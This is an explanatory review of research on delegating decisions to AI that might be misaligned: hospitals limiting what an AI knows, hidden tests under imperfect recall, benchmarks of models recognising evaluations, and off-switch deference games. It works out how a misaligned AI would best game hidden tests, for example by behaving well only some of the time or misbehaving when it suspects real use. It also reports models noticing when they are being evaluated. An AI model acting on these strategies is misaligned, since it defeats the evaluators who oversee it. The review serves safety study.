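Hedging has this advantage only when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. Suppose 30% do, and the attribute marks 30% of patients. To get the other 70% treated, the AI would have to claim that at least 35% of all patients need treatment, but the records show that only 30% do. The best case is 0.3 and the worst is −0.3. Marking fewer patients shrinks both by the same amount, so the hospital should reveal this attribute if the best case has a weight above 1/2 and otherwise reveal nothing. A hospital with a fixed limit on harm might still stop partway, for example by marking no more than 10% of patients. When more than two-thirds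 of patients need treatment, the same reasoning applies in reverse. The hospital would treat everyone by default, and the AI can only influence who is left out.

A hospital with records on several subgroups can choose separately for each. In an example from Fudenberg and Liang, 65% of patients in one subgroup need treatment, as do 52% in another.

- In the 65% subgroup, the hospital can hedge by marking off 30% of the patients. Moving from there to full trust improves the best case by only 0.05 and worsens the worst case by 0.35. The hospital should hedge once the weight on the best case falls below 7/8.
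- In the 52% subgroup, the hospital can safely mark off only 4% of the patients, so hedging gives up most of what the AI could contribute. Full trust improves the best case by 0.44 and worsens the worst case by 0.48. The hospital should hedge only once the weight falls below about 0.52.

As fear of misalignment grows, the hospital should generally hedge in the subgroups between a third and two-thirds, starting with those furthest from 50% and finishing with those closest to it. Once the best case has a weight below 1/2, the hospital should stop telling the AI anything about any subgroup.

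### Revealing only the clear cases

So far, the hospital has known nothing about how informative an attribute might be, but sometimes it will have some idea. For example, a doctor might believe that some patterns of irregular heartbeat are strong evidence that a patient needs an ablation, but that no pattern is strong evidence that a patient doesn't need one.

The June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* makes more use of this kind of knowledge. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also replace the AI's report with a different safeguard, in which the hospital fixes the share of each group that it will treat and the AI picks the patients. In the first example, fixing the share at 40% improves the worst case from −0.6 to −0.4, because a hostile AI can no longer get 60% of patients treated. The hedge point disappears because it existed only to stop the AI from getting the larger group treated.

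If the hospital gives the worst case more weight than the best, fixing the share isn't enough to make the AI worth using, because each unit of possible gain still comes with a unit of possible loss. But limiting what the AI knows can improve this trade-off.

Suppose 16 of a group of 36 patients would benefit from treatment, and the hospital gives the best case a weight of only 3/8. If the AI can use any information and picks 16 patients, the hospital gets 16 at best and −16 at worst, a weighted average of −4, which is worse than treating nobody.

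Now suppose the hospital limits the AI to six patients and gives it only information that might identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. An aligned AI picks six who benefit, for a payoff of 6. A hostile AI picks the worst six it can find, but on average two of them benefit anyway, for a payoff of 2 − 4 = −2. The weighted average is 3/8 × 6 − 5/8 × 2 = 1, so using the AI is now worthwhile, even though the hospital gives more weight to the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang show that this is the best design for a hospital with these weights.

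The limit is one-sided because the hospital would otherwise treat nobody in this group. An aligned AI helps by finding patients who will clearly benefit. Information about who clearly won't benefit is more useful to a hostile AI, which could use it to choose the wrong patients.

But the hospital can't withhold all of the second kind, because identifying patients who will benefit lowers the probability that the others will. Once six certain cases are set apart, 10 of the other 30 patients would benefit, exactly a third. Setting apart a seventh would push the rest below a third. A more cautious hospital would require a minimum higher than a third, so it would have to set apart fewer patients. This is why the best design for intermediate levels of trust identifies a rare segment with high need and pools everyone else. If the hospital would otherwise treat everyone, the limit is reversed, and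 the AI should be able to identify patients who clearly won't benefit.

This version also has a simple rule for where to withdraw trust first. Fudenberg and Liang use three age groups as an example, and their formula gives these cutoffs:

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Use the AI if the best case has a weight above |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.10 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.29 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.44 |

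The hospital should stop using the AI for the over-75s first and for the youngest group last, because it can't guarantee that the patients a hostile AI picks will benefit at a higher rate than the average for their age group. The rate it can guarantee is at most 10% for the over-75s and 44% for the youngest group.

The ranking uses distance from 50% because a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong treatment did three times as much harm, the hospital would treat only patients with at least a 75% chance of benefiting, and the ranking would use a scaled distance from 75%.

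### How much depends on the assumptions

The worst case combines a hostile AI with the most dangerous possible attribute. If the attribute in the first example had nothing to do with need, the AI could tell the same lie, but 40% of the patients treated would need treatment anyway, so the hospital would lose 0.12 instead of 0.6. An aligned AI would gain nothing from knowing such an attribute.

In an appendix to the 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang treat the AI's alignment and the attribute's usefulness as separate uncertainties, for groups in which fewer than a third of patients need treatment. The attribute is either useful, meaning that all the marked patients need treatment, or useless. If the AI is aligned but the attribute is useless, the hospital gets 0. It also gets 0 if the AI is hostile but the attribute is useful, because the most harmful thing the AI can do is report that the attribute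 is useless. The decision therefore depends on the other two combinations, and the hospital should reveal the attribute if the AI is more likely to be aligned than the attribute is to be useless. For example, a hospital that is 70% confident that the attribute is useful should reveal it if the AI has more than a 30% chance of being aligned.

Both versions also assume that the AI knows exactly how the attribute relates to need. This assumption suits a very capable AI, which might work out the relationship from theory without data. A hostile AI that knew nothing about the relationship could still get the larger group treated, but the hospital would lose only 0.12 on average.

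In the 2025 version, the hospital must also know how many patients have the attribute. If it thinks 15% of patients have it when 25% do, the harm can reach 0.25. But the cap holds even if the AI has secretly worked out more about individual patients, because the hospital treats all patients with the attribute alike.

The 2026 version has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The hospital no longer needs to know how common the attribute is, but the AI picks individual patients, so anything it can infer about them matters. In the example with 36 patients, a hostile AI that could work out who benefits would pick six who don't. The worst case would fall from −2 to −6 and the weighted average from 1 to −1.5, so the hospital would do better not to use the AI. It's also unclear how a real hospital would show that no set of patients the AI can identify falls below a third. Fudenberg and Liang leave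 this for future work.

Finally, the hospital makes its choice only once. Over many rounds it could learn from outcomes, but good early results might not mean that the AI is aligned. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models advisers whose motives are uncertain and who gain credibility by consistently providing accurate, valuable information. He also describes when it pays an adviser to cash in on that reputation. A hostile AI could behave well while the hospital reveals little, then lie once it reveals more. (Testing the AI without letting it know which tasks are tests is a separate approach.)

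A principal who can't control what the AI sees can instead limit how much to believe it. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser that tells the truth with a known probability and can otherwise say anything. They show that the principal can get the best guaranteed average payoff by setting a "trust region". The principal takes the adviser's stated probabilities at face value inside the region and moves any others to its edge. For example, a hospital whose region ran from 20% to 70% would treat a report of 95% as 70%.

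### If the AI is mildly biased or just mistaken

Most biased advisers don't want the exact opposite of what the principal wants. The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model reports the truth only in broad categories, but has no reason to reverse it. A principal who plans for a hostile AI can therefore end up telling a mildly biased one too little.

Suppose an AI favours treatment too much and treats anyone with more than a 30% chance of needing it. In the first example's best case, every patient in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. The AI then agrees with the hospital about every patient, so the hospital still gets 0.4.

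The hospital can lose at most about 0.14 with this AI, which happens when about 43% of the smaller group and 38% of the larger group need treatment. The hospital would then rather treat nobody, while the AI would like to treat everyone. The records rule that out, so the AI exaggerates the need in the larger group and gets those patients treated. With a best case of 0.4 and a worst case of −0.14, revealing the attribute is worthwhile if the best case has a weight above about 0.26. For an AI that might be hostile, the threshold is 0.6.

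Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment as an open question, and note that their argument for using only two-valued attributes fails if the AI might be partially aligned. A principal that knows the AI's bias can instead use the methods for a known bias. Herrmann and colleagues argue that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem even to a moderately misaligned AI, if its better knowledge or wider range of actions brings large enough gains.

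A merely mistaken AI is a different case, because it doesn't choose its errors to do harm. Fudenberg and Liang note that richer data improves an ordinary prediction system's decisions unless it causes statistical problems such as overfitting, where the system learns patterns that exist only in its training data. Suppose an AI gets the first example exactly right nine times in ten and makes the worst possible mistake the other time. Revealing the attribute is still worth 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3 on average. The hospital can estimate this error rate by checking the AI's predictions for past patients whose outcomes it knows. The same check is much weaker evidence about a hostile AI, which could answer correctly whenever it suspects it is being tested.

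## Can hiding which tasks are tests expose or restrain a misaligned AI?

A principal who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned can give it practice tasks and see how it behaves. But a misaligned AI that recognises a practice task can behave well until the real work begins. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which some of the company's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests.

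*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses what a principal gains by keeping an AI unsure whether a task is a test. The hospital in the earlier examples limited what the AI could learn about patients, but here the AI can know everything about the task except whether it is real.

### Why a recognisable test is worthless

Suppose a company is thinking of letting an AI pay its suppliers. The AI can behave well by paying the right accounts, or misbehave by diverting money. Chen and colleagues use these payoffs:

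| Outcome | Company and aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI not deployed | 0 | 0 |
| AI deployed and behaves well | G | −1 |
| AI deployed and misbehaves | −1 | R |

As a deliberate worst case, the misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than be deployed and behave well. Actions in a test have no direct payoff for anyone and matter only because the company uses them to decide whether to deploy the AI.

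Let G be 0.5 and R be 1, and suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI is misaligned. A misaligned AI misbehaves if deployed, so a company that deploys without testing expects 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05. If the company runs tests that the AI can recognise, both types pass, so the company learns nothing and still expects 0.05, however many tests it runs. A company that could see the AI's type would deploy only an aligned one and expect 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

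### Making the AI forget

The company can do better if it can impose *imperfect recall*, meaning the AI can't remember earlier rounds and so can't tell which round it is in. This would be hard to do to a person, but the company can run identical copies of an AI, or reset it to the same starting state after each test. It also has to make the tests look like the real task.

The standard example of imperfect recall is the absentminded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. In a version with payoffs from Tewolde and colleagues, a driver comes to three identical exits in turn and can't remember how many they have already passed. Taking the third exit is worth 10, taking either of the others is worth 0, and missing all three is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. The best plan is to drive past each exit with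 probability 20/27, or about 74%, which is worth 1.83 on average.

A misaligned AI in the company's tests has a similar problem. Suppose the company runs N tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. The AI knows this rule but not which round it is in. Misbehaving benefits the AI only in the last round, when the task is real, and misbehaving any earlier prevents its deployment.

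Let p be the probability that the misaligned AI behaves well in a round. This has to be the same in every round, because the AI can't tell the rounds apart. It passes all N tests with probability pᴺ. Once deployed, it misbehaves with probability 1 − p and gets R, or behaves well with probability p and gets −1. Its expected payoff is therefore

pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p] = pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p].

Raising p makes the AI more likely to be deployed but less likely to misbehave once it is. The slope of this payoff is pᴺ⁻¹ × [NR − (N + 1)(R + 1)p], which is positive for small p and negative for large p. The payoff peaks where the bracket is zero:

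p = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

This matches the formula in the paper's appendix. When R is 1, a misaligned AI facing one test behaves well, and so passes, only a quarter of the time. The company's expected payoff then rises from 0.05 to 0.303.

| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well in each round | Chance of passing every test | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.050 |
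| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.013 | 0.349 |
| No limit | approaches 0.5 | approaches 0 | approaches 0.350 |

The last column is 0.35 + 0.3 × pᴺ × [0.5p − (1 − p)]. (One equation in the paper's proof has −1 in place of −(1 − p), but the proof then uses the correct version.) Extra tests make a misaligned AI behave better in each round, which helps it pass, but they also give it more chances to fail. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger.

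The result assumes that the AI sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. Theorists disagree about what someone in the driver's position should believe on reaching an exit, and under some rules the driver would abandon the original plan partway through. Chen and colleagues consider only AIs whose rules for forming beliefs and choosing actions keep them on the original plan.

### Exposing a misaligned AI or restraining it

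Hidden tests have two effects. The first is *screening*: a misaligned AI sometimes misbehaves in a test and reveals that it is misaligned. The second is *disciplining*: a misaligned AI that passes still behaves well some of the time in real use, because it can't be sure that the testing is over.

In the example, disciplining a misaligned AI doesn't improve its behavior enough to make it worth deploying. The company would knowingly deploy one only if it behaved well at least 1/(G + 1) of the time, which is two-thirds here. But if the AI behaved well more than R/(R + 1) of the time, which is half here, it would expect to lose by being deployed. No value of p satisfies both the company and the AI, so the company should try to keep misaligned AIs out. Chen and colleagues show that this holds whenever R is at most 1/G.

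If R is greater than 1/G, the company can profit from a misaligned AI. If R is 4, for example, the AI values a chance to misbehave so much that it would accept behaving well up to 80% of the time. The company can announce that it will run many tests and deploy the AI if it behaves well in at least, say, 79% of them. It will almost surely deploy an AI that behaves well slightly more often than that and reject one that does so slightly less often, so the misaligned AI aims just above the cutoff. As the company runs more tests and moves the cutoff towards 80%, its payoff approaches 0.35 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.41, which is more than it would get by identifying and rejecting every misaligned AI.

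A misaligned AI is easier to restrain if its misalignment is milder, so that it would rather be deployed and behave well than not be deployed. If its payoff is 4 from misbehaving and 1 from behaving well, three hidden tests are enough to make it behave well every time, and the company then gets the full payoff of 0.5.

### What if the company can't keep its word?

The 0.41 depends on the company's threat not to deploy an AI that fails too many tests, which the company may not want to carry out. With R at 4, it expects even a misaligned AI to behave well nearly 80% of the time, so it would gain by deploying such an AI anyway. An AI that expects the company to give in has no reason to behave well. Without a way to commit itself, the company can get at most 0.35. Five tests achieve this, because a misaligned AI then behaves well exactly two-thirds of the time and the company gains nothing by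 deploying it.

When R is 1, the company doesn't need to commit to its rule, because it will want to follow the rule whether the AI passes or fails. An AI that fails a test must be misaligned and isn't worth deploying, while one that passes is probably aligned.

The company could also keep the AI unsure by letting it remember everything but choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose any number from 0 to 5 is equally likely, and the company deploys the AI if it behaves well in every test. A misaligned AI does best by misbehaving in the first round, because any round in which it behaves well might be real, which would lower its payoff by 1. The company catches it unless the number drawn was 0, so the company's expected payoff is 0.35 − 0.3/6 = 0.30. This is much better than 0.05, but to match five forgotten tests, the company would have to draw from a range that goes above 200.

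Random testing also depends much more on commitment. If the company draws 0, it is supposed to deploy the AI untested. It would rather run one test first, since it expects a misaligned AI to misbehave straight away. But an AI that expects this extra test will behave well in it. Chen and colleagues prove that, in their worst case, a company that can't commit gains nothing from testing an AI with perfect memory. In this example the company gets 0.05, and would get 0 if it had initially been too suspicious to deploy the AI.

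### If the AI gets clues

The tests in this model are perfect copies of the real task, and real tests rarely are. Suppose the AI gets a clue in each round that points to "test" or "real" and is right 90% of the time. When it faces only a few tests, a misaligned AI behaves well if the clue points to "test" and misbehaves if it points to "real". It passes five tests 59% of the time, compared with about 1% when it has no clue. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these payoffs for the company, with R back at 1:

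| How often the clue is right | 5 tests | 50 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.349 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 90% | 0.199 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| 99% | 0.069 | 0.171 | 0.310 |

Good clues about which tasks are tests slow screening down a lot, but they don't stop it. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will almost surely expose a misaligned AI, as long as every clue it might see has at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test. There must be at least one clue after which a misaligned AI sometimes misbehaves, because otherwise deployment would have negative value for it. If that clue keeps appearing in tests, the AI will eventually misbehave during one.

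The guarantee no longer applies when some clues appear only in real use, but screening can still work if there are few enough of these clues. Suppose a misaligned AI with R = 1 recognises some real tasks with certainty and has no information about the rest. If it recognises fewer than half of the real tasks, enough tests will still expose it. If it recognises more than half, adding tests eventually stops helping.

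The company must also be able to judge every test correctly. Chen and colleagues say a mathematical proof is easy to check, but doubt that long projects with many steps would be as easy to check or simulate. They add that a misaligned AI may take less care to pass the tests if it expects the company to replace it with an AI that has similar goals.

### Tests with more than one scenario

Real testing usually covers several kinds of task, which makes a misaligned AI's best response harder to predict. Tewolde and colleagues extend the model to several test scenarios and several rounds of real use. A misaligned AI might then behave perfectly in one scenario so that it can misbehave in another. For example, if the company tests an AI on essays and code, the AI might never misbehave on essays, so its record on them would reveal nothing about its goals.

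Finding the best strategy under imperfect recall is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tewolde and colleagues compared eight methods on 61 generated problems, some about testing AIs, some about privacy and some with random payoffs. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it runs to completion, did so on 28% of the problems. A version of *regret matching*, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, converged on an answer in 90%. On a testing problem with about 4 million points in its decision tree, this version took 7 minutes, compared with 45 for ordinary gradient descent.

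Regret matching has a weaker guarantee than Gurobi. It looks for a strategy that the AI couldn't improve by changing what it does at any one decision, and such a strategy can be far from the best one. But on the testing problems that Gurobi solved, regret matching found equally good strategies. A company could therefore use regret matching to estimate how a misaligned AI would respond to a set of tests before running them, though the company would still have to guess the AI's payoffs.

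### How well can models recognise tests?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the main purpose was to get a useful output or to evaluate the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

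The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, a measure called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.4, which is several versions older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

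A two-way clue in the model that is right 90% of the time in both settings has an AUROC of 0.9, so Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly as well informed as the AI in the middle row of the last table. If no other factor mattered, a company could still expose a misaligned AI, but it might need dozens of tests instead of five.

But an average can hide tests that are easy to spot. On some of the benchmarks, three of the strongest models gave an average score above 0.83. If a company tests an AI only on tasks like these, the clues that mark real work may never turn up in a test. Running more of the same tests won't help, so the company would need more realistic ones.

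The models also often mistook real use for a test. In a separate comparison, six models judged real coding sessions. They classified sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as tests 41% of the time, those with OpenAI's models 53% of the time, and those with Google's models 60% of the time. A misaligned AI that makes this mistake has a reason to behave well in real use. However, the models may have been unusually suspicious because the researchers had just asked them about evaluations.

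The same comparison shows that the results depend on which model took part in the conversation, which makes studies hard to compare. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues, which had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC on that benchmark was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress, because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

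Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that hid its ability would score too low.

### Do models notice without being asked?

Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test:

- Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, as Li and colleagues report.
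- GPT-5 showed awareness that it was being evaluated for alignment in 14% of samples, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.
- Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

These rates come from different tests, so they don't show a trend from one model to the next. They also leave out cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could detect signs of such recognition in the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic looked for similar signs in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, these signs suggested that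 in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

Even an aligned AI can recognise a test, so the important question is whether it then behaves differently. GPT-5 deceived less often when it mentioned being tested, but Apollo Research found that differences between the test environments explained this pattern. Within a single environment there was no consistent link between awareness and deception, although GPT-5 might still behave better in tests than in real use. Experiments that change a model's internal activity provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues cite several in which models behaved differently on safety tests after researchers strengthened or removed the signals linked to recognising a test.

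Some evaluators now put less weight on good results for this reason. Apollo Research found no serious misalignment when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo as concluding that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

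The problem seems to have grown with OpenAI's next release. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. More frequent signs of recognition don't prove that future models will always know, and hidden tests can work on a model that usually guesses correctly but still has some doubt. However, the increase makes the same score weaker evidence of alignment for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

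## Does a delegate that knows less defer more, and is it easier to oversee?

A principal who can't determine an AI's goals by testing might settle for an AI that checks with them before it acts. *Deference* means waiting for the principal's decision, or accepting it, when the delegate could act alone. According to a well-known argument, an AI that is unsure what a human wants has a reason to defer to that human.

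### Why an unsure AI waits

The argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which an AI is considering one action. The AI wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know how the human would value the action. It can act immediately, which bypasses the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the AI off.

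Suppose the action is worth 1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits, a human who knows their own preferences will allow the action only when it is worth 1, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average.

If the human always chooses correctly and waiting does no harm in itself, waiting is never worse for an aligned AI than the alternatives, because the human's choice gives it information about whether the action is good. But an AI that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, so even a small doubt about the human's judgment will lead it to act alone.

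Suppose the human makes the wrong call one time in ten. An AI that is certain the action is good gets 1 by acting and 0.9 by waiting, so it acts. An AI that thinks the action has a 60% chance of being good waits, because waiting is worth 0.46 and its best alternative is worth 0. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 0.85 and waiting 0.845, so the AI slightly prefers to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies an AI that estimates a human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human isn't fully rational, the AI will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

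Keeping an AI unsure doesn't make the human better off in this game. An AI that knew whether the action was good could take it only in the good cases and get 0.6 without asking anyone. An unsure AI paired with a human who makes mistakes gets 0.46.

Deference is more useful when the AI is wrong about how much it knows. Suppose the AI's reading of the human's preferences is right 80% of the time, but the AI treats it as certain. It acts alone whenever the reading is favourable, and gets 0.32 on average. An AI that allowed for errors in the same reading would wait and get 0.46. The overconfident AI does worse because it overestimates how accurate its reading is, and taking the reading away is only one way to fix that.

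An AI that is too uncertain is of little use. For example, an assistant might propose one of ten flights, only one of which suits the traveller. Booking the right flight is worth 1 and booking a wrong one −1. An assistant that knows nothing about the traveller proposes the right flight 10% of the time, and one that knows a lot does so 80% of the time. Both do best by asking before they book, since the traveller can then turn down a wrong flight, which is worth 0. The first assistant is therefore worth 0.1 to the traveller and the second 0.8.

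The original game also ignores the burden of answering requests. If answering one reduces the traveller's payoff by 0.15, the well-informed assistant still asks, since 0.65 is better than the 0.6 it would get by booking without approval. The ignorant assistant does nothing, because its proposal is worth less than the 0.15 lost to the interruption. This is safe, but it leaves the trip to Chicago unbooked.

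Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation where the AI received a noisy observation of a customer's preferences. The AI was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered its value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for an AI with an off switch: people can safely turn it off, it neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and it pursues its objectives effectively the rest of the time. An AI that knows too little about its user will not meet the third requirement.

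The argument has two other limits. If the AI can learn the human's preferences some other way, it may gain by disabling the switch, learning them, and then deciding for itself. The argument also assumes that the AI wants what the human wants. A misaligned AI may not care whether the human would approve, so uncertainty about that gives it no reason to wait.

### When each side knows something different

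In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the shared goal. Their main example is a user who wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is written for one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

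| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the user agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

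The two can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code gains 3 or loses 1, so it has a positive average payoff. When the AI does ask, the user can infer that the code is modern, and agrees only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best possible plan, and it requires the AI to bypass a perfectly rational user half the time, even though both want the same thing.

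Changing what each side can see changes both the payoff and how often the AI defers:

| AI sees | User sees | Best average payoff | Does the AI defer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Version | 1 | Always |
| Code type | Version | 1.75 | Only on modern code |
| Code type and version | Version | 2 | Never needs to |
| Code type | Code type and version | 2 | Can always do so |

Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, at least one optimal plan has the AI always defer. They also prove that at least one optimal plan has the AI never defer if the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows. Both results hold even when neither side knows everything.

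Hiding the code type from the AI therefore makes it defer, but lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. Letting the AI see the code type but ordering it to wait every time also lowers the payoff to 1, because the AI can't use what it knows. If the AI can instead tell the user the code type, the payoff rises to 2, and the AI can leave every decision to the user. This works because the AI has no reason to lie, though a misaligned AI might have one.

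### Knowing less can mean asking less

It would be natural to expect deference to rise steadily as the AI learns less. Garber and colleagues disprove this with an AI that fixes bugs. The user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. Only the user knows their own skill. The AI can try to fix everything, but may introduce new bugs, which matters more to experts:

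| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

An AI that can count the bugs should go ahead when there are many, since the fix helps everyone. When there are few or some, it should ask the user. Novices will say yes and experts will say no, so the AI and the user get every positive payoff and avoid every negative one. Their average payoff is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6, or about 1.83.

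Now suppose the AI can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few. When there are more than a few, fixing them is worth 3.5 on average to a novice and 0.5 to an expert, so the AI should go ahead without asking. It should ask only when there are few bugs, which makes it ask half as often as the better-informed AI. The average payoff falls to 5/3, or about 1.67, because the AI now sometimes changes an expert's code when there are only some bugs and the expert would prefer it didn't.

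An AI that can't see the bugs at all goes back to asking every time:

| What the AI sees | How often it asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 1.50 |
| Few bugs, or more than a few | 1 time in 3 | 1.67 |
| Few, some or many bugs | 2 times in 3 | 1.83 |
| Number of bugs and the user's skill | Never needs to | 1.83 |

The payoffs in this table never fall as the AI learns more. Garber and colleagues show more generally that when the AI and the human share a goal and follow the best joint plan, making either of them less informed can never raise their payoff. This result extends Blackwell's theorem to two decision makers, and it requires that the noise added to one side's observations doesn't reveal what the other side saw. For example, a signal that shows the human only whether the two observations match may look cruder than the observations themselves, but it can be more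 useful because it contains some of the AI's information.

The joint plan is demanding for the human, who has to work out what each request implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores these implications and decides only from what they can see. In that case, giving the AI more information still never lowers the payoff, provided the AI responds as well as it can, but giving the human more information sometimes does.

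Closing the knowledge gap by giving the user more information can also make the AI defer less. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the AI asks every time when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the full number, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Letting the AI say more can have the same effect. In another example, the AI sees one of three possible facts, two of which are rare. If it can't send messages, it always defers. If it can choose between two messages, it defers only when it sees a rare fact, using the messages to tell the human which one, and acts alone in the common case. If it can choose among three messages, it can report everything it sees and again leave every decision to the human.

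Garber and colleagues argue that a human may want the AI to defer even when acting alone maximizes the human's payoff in the model, because the model may leave out some of what the human cares about. In the file-deletion game, always waiting lowers the human's payoff by 0.75 per task compared with the best plan. Under that plan the AI acts alone in half of the tasks, so always waiting is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, more than 1.5 of unmodelled harm each time the AI would have acted alone.

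### Requests that the human ignores

Deference also depends on what the human does with a request. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. The robot can detect whether the shelf is sound, but its operator can't see the sensor data. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so by the operator's estimate the grab has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

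Asking lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator treats a request as routine, they still estimate that the grab is worth 49 and approve it. The robot can predict this, so it doesn't ask, even when it knows that the shelf will collapse.

If the operator understands that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsound, the request alone is enough for the operator to stop the grab. The average payoff then rises from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271. Even if the robot doesn't know whether the operator cares more about safety or speed, asking is worthwhile if there is at least a 12% chance that the operator would want to stop a dangerous grab.

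Making the robot less informed would remove this benefit, because a robot that couldn't inspect the shelf couldn't save its requests for dangerous cases. If it asked every time, the operator would learn nothing from its requests and would approve them all, for an average payoff of 49 − 100 = −51. Tong recommends designing the interface so that requests are credible, for instance by making them scarce. Without credible requests, the operator may have to learn from accidents.

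### When a weaker delegate follows good advice

Deference can also mean accepting advice. *Credibility, efficiency and the structure of authority* (Hidir and Migrow, 2021) shows that a principal may benefit from giving authority to a delegate that is bad at finding things out. This result is about ability, because the weak delegate can look for the same evidence as a strong one but finds it harder to get.

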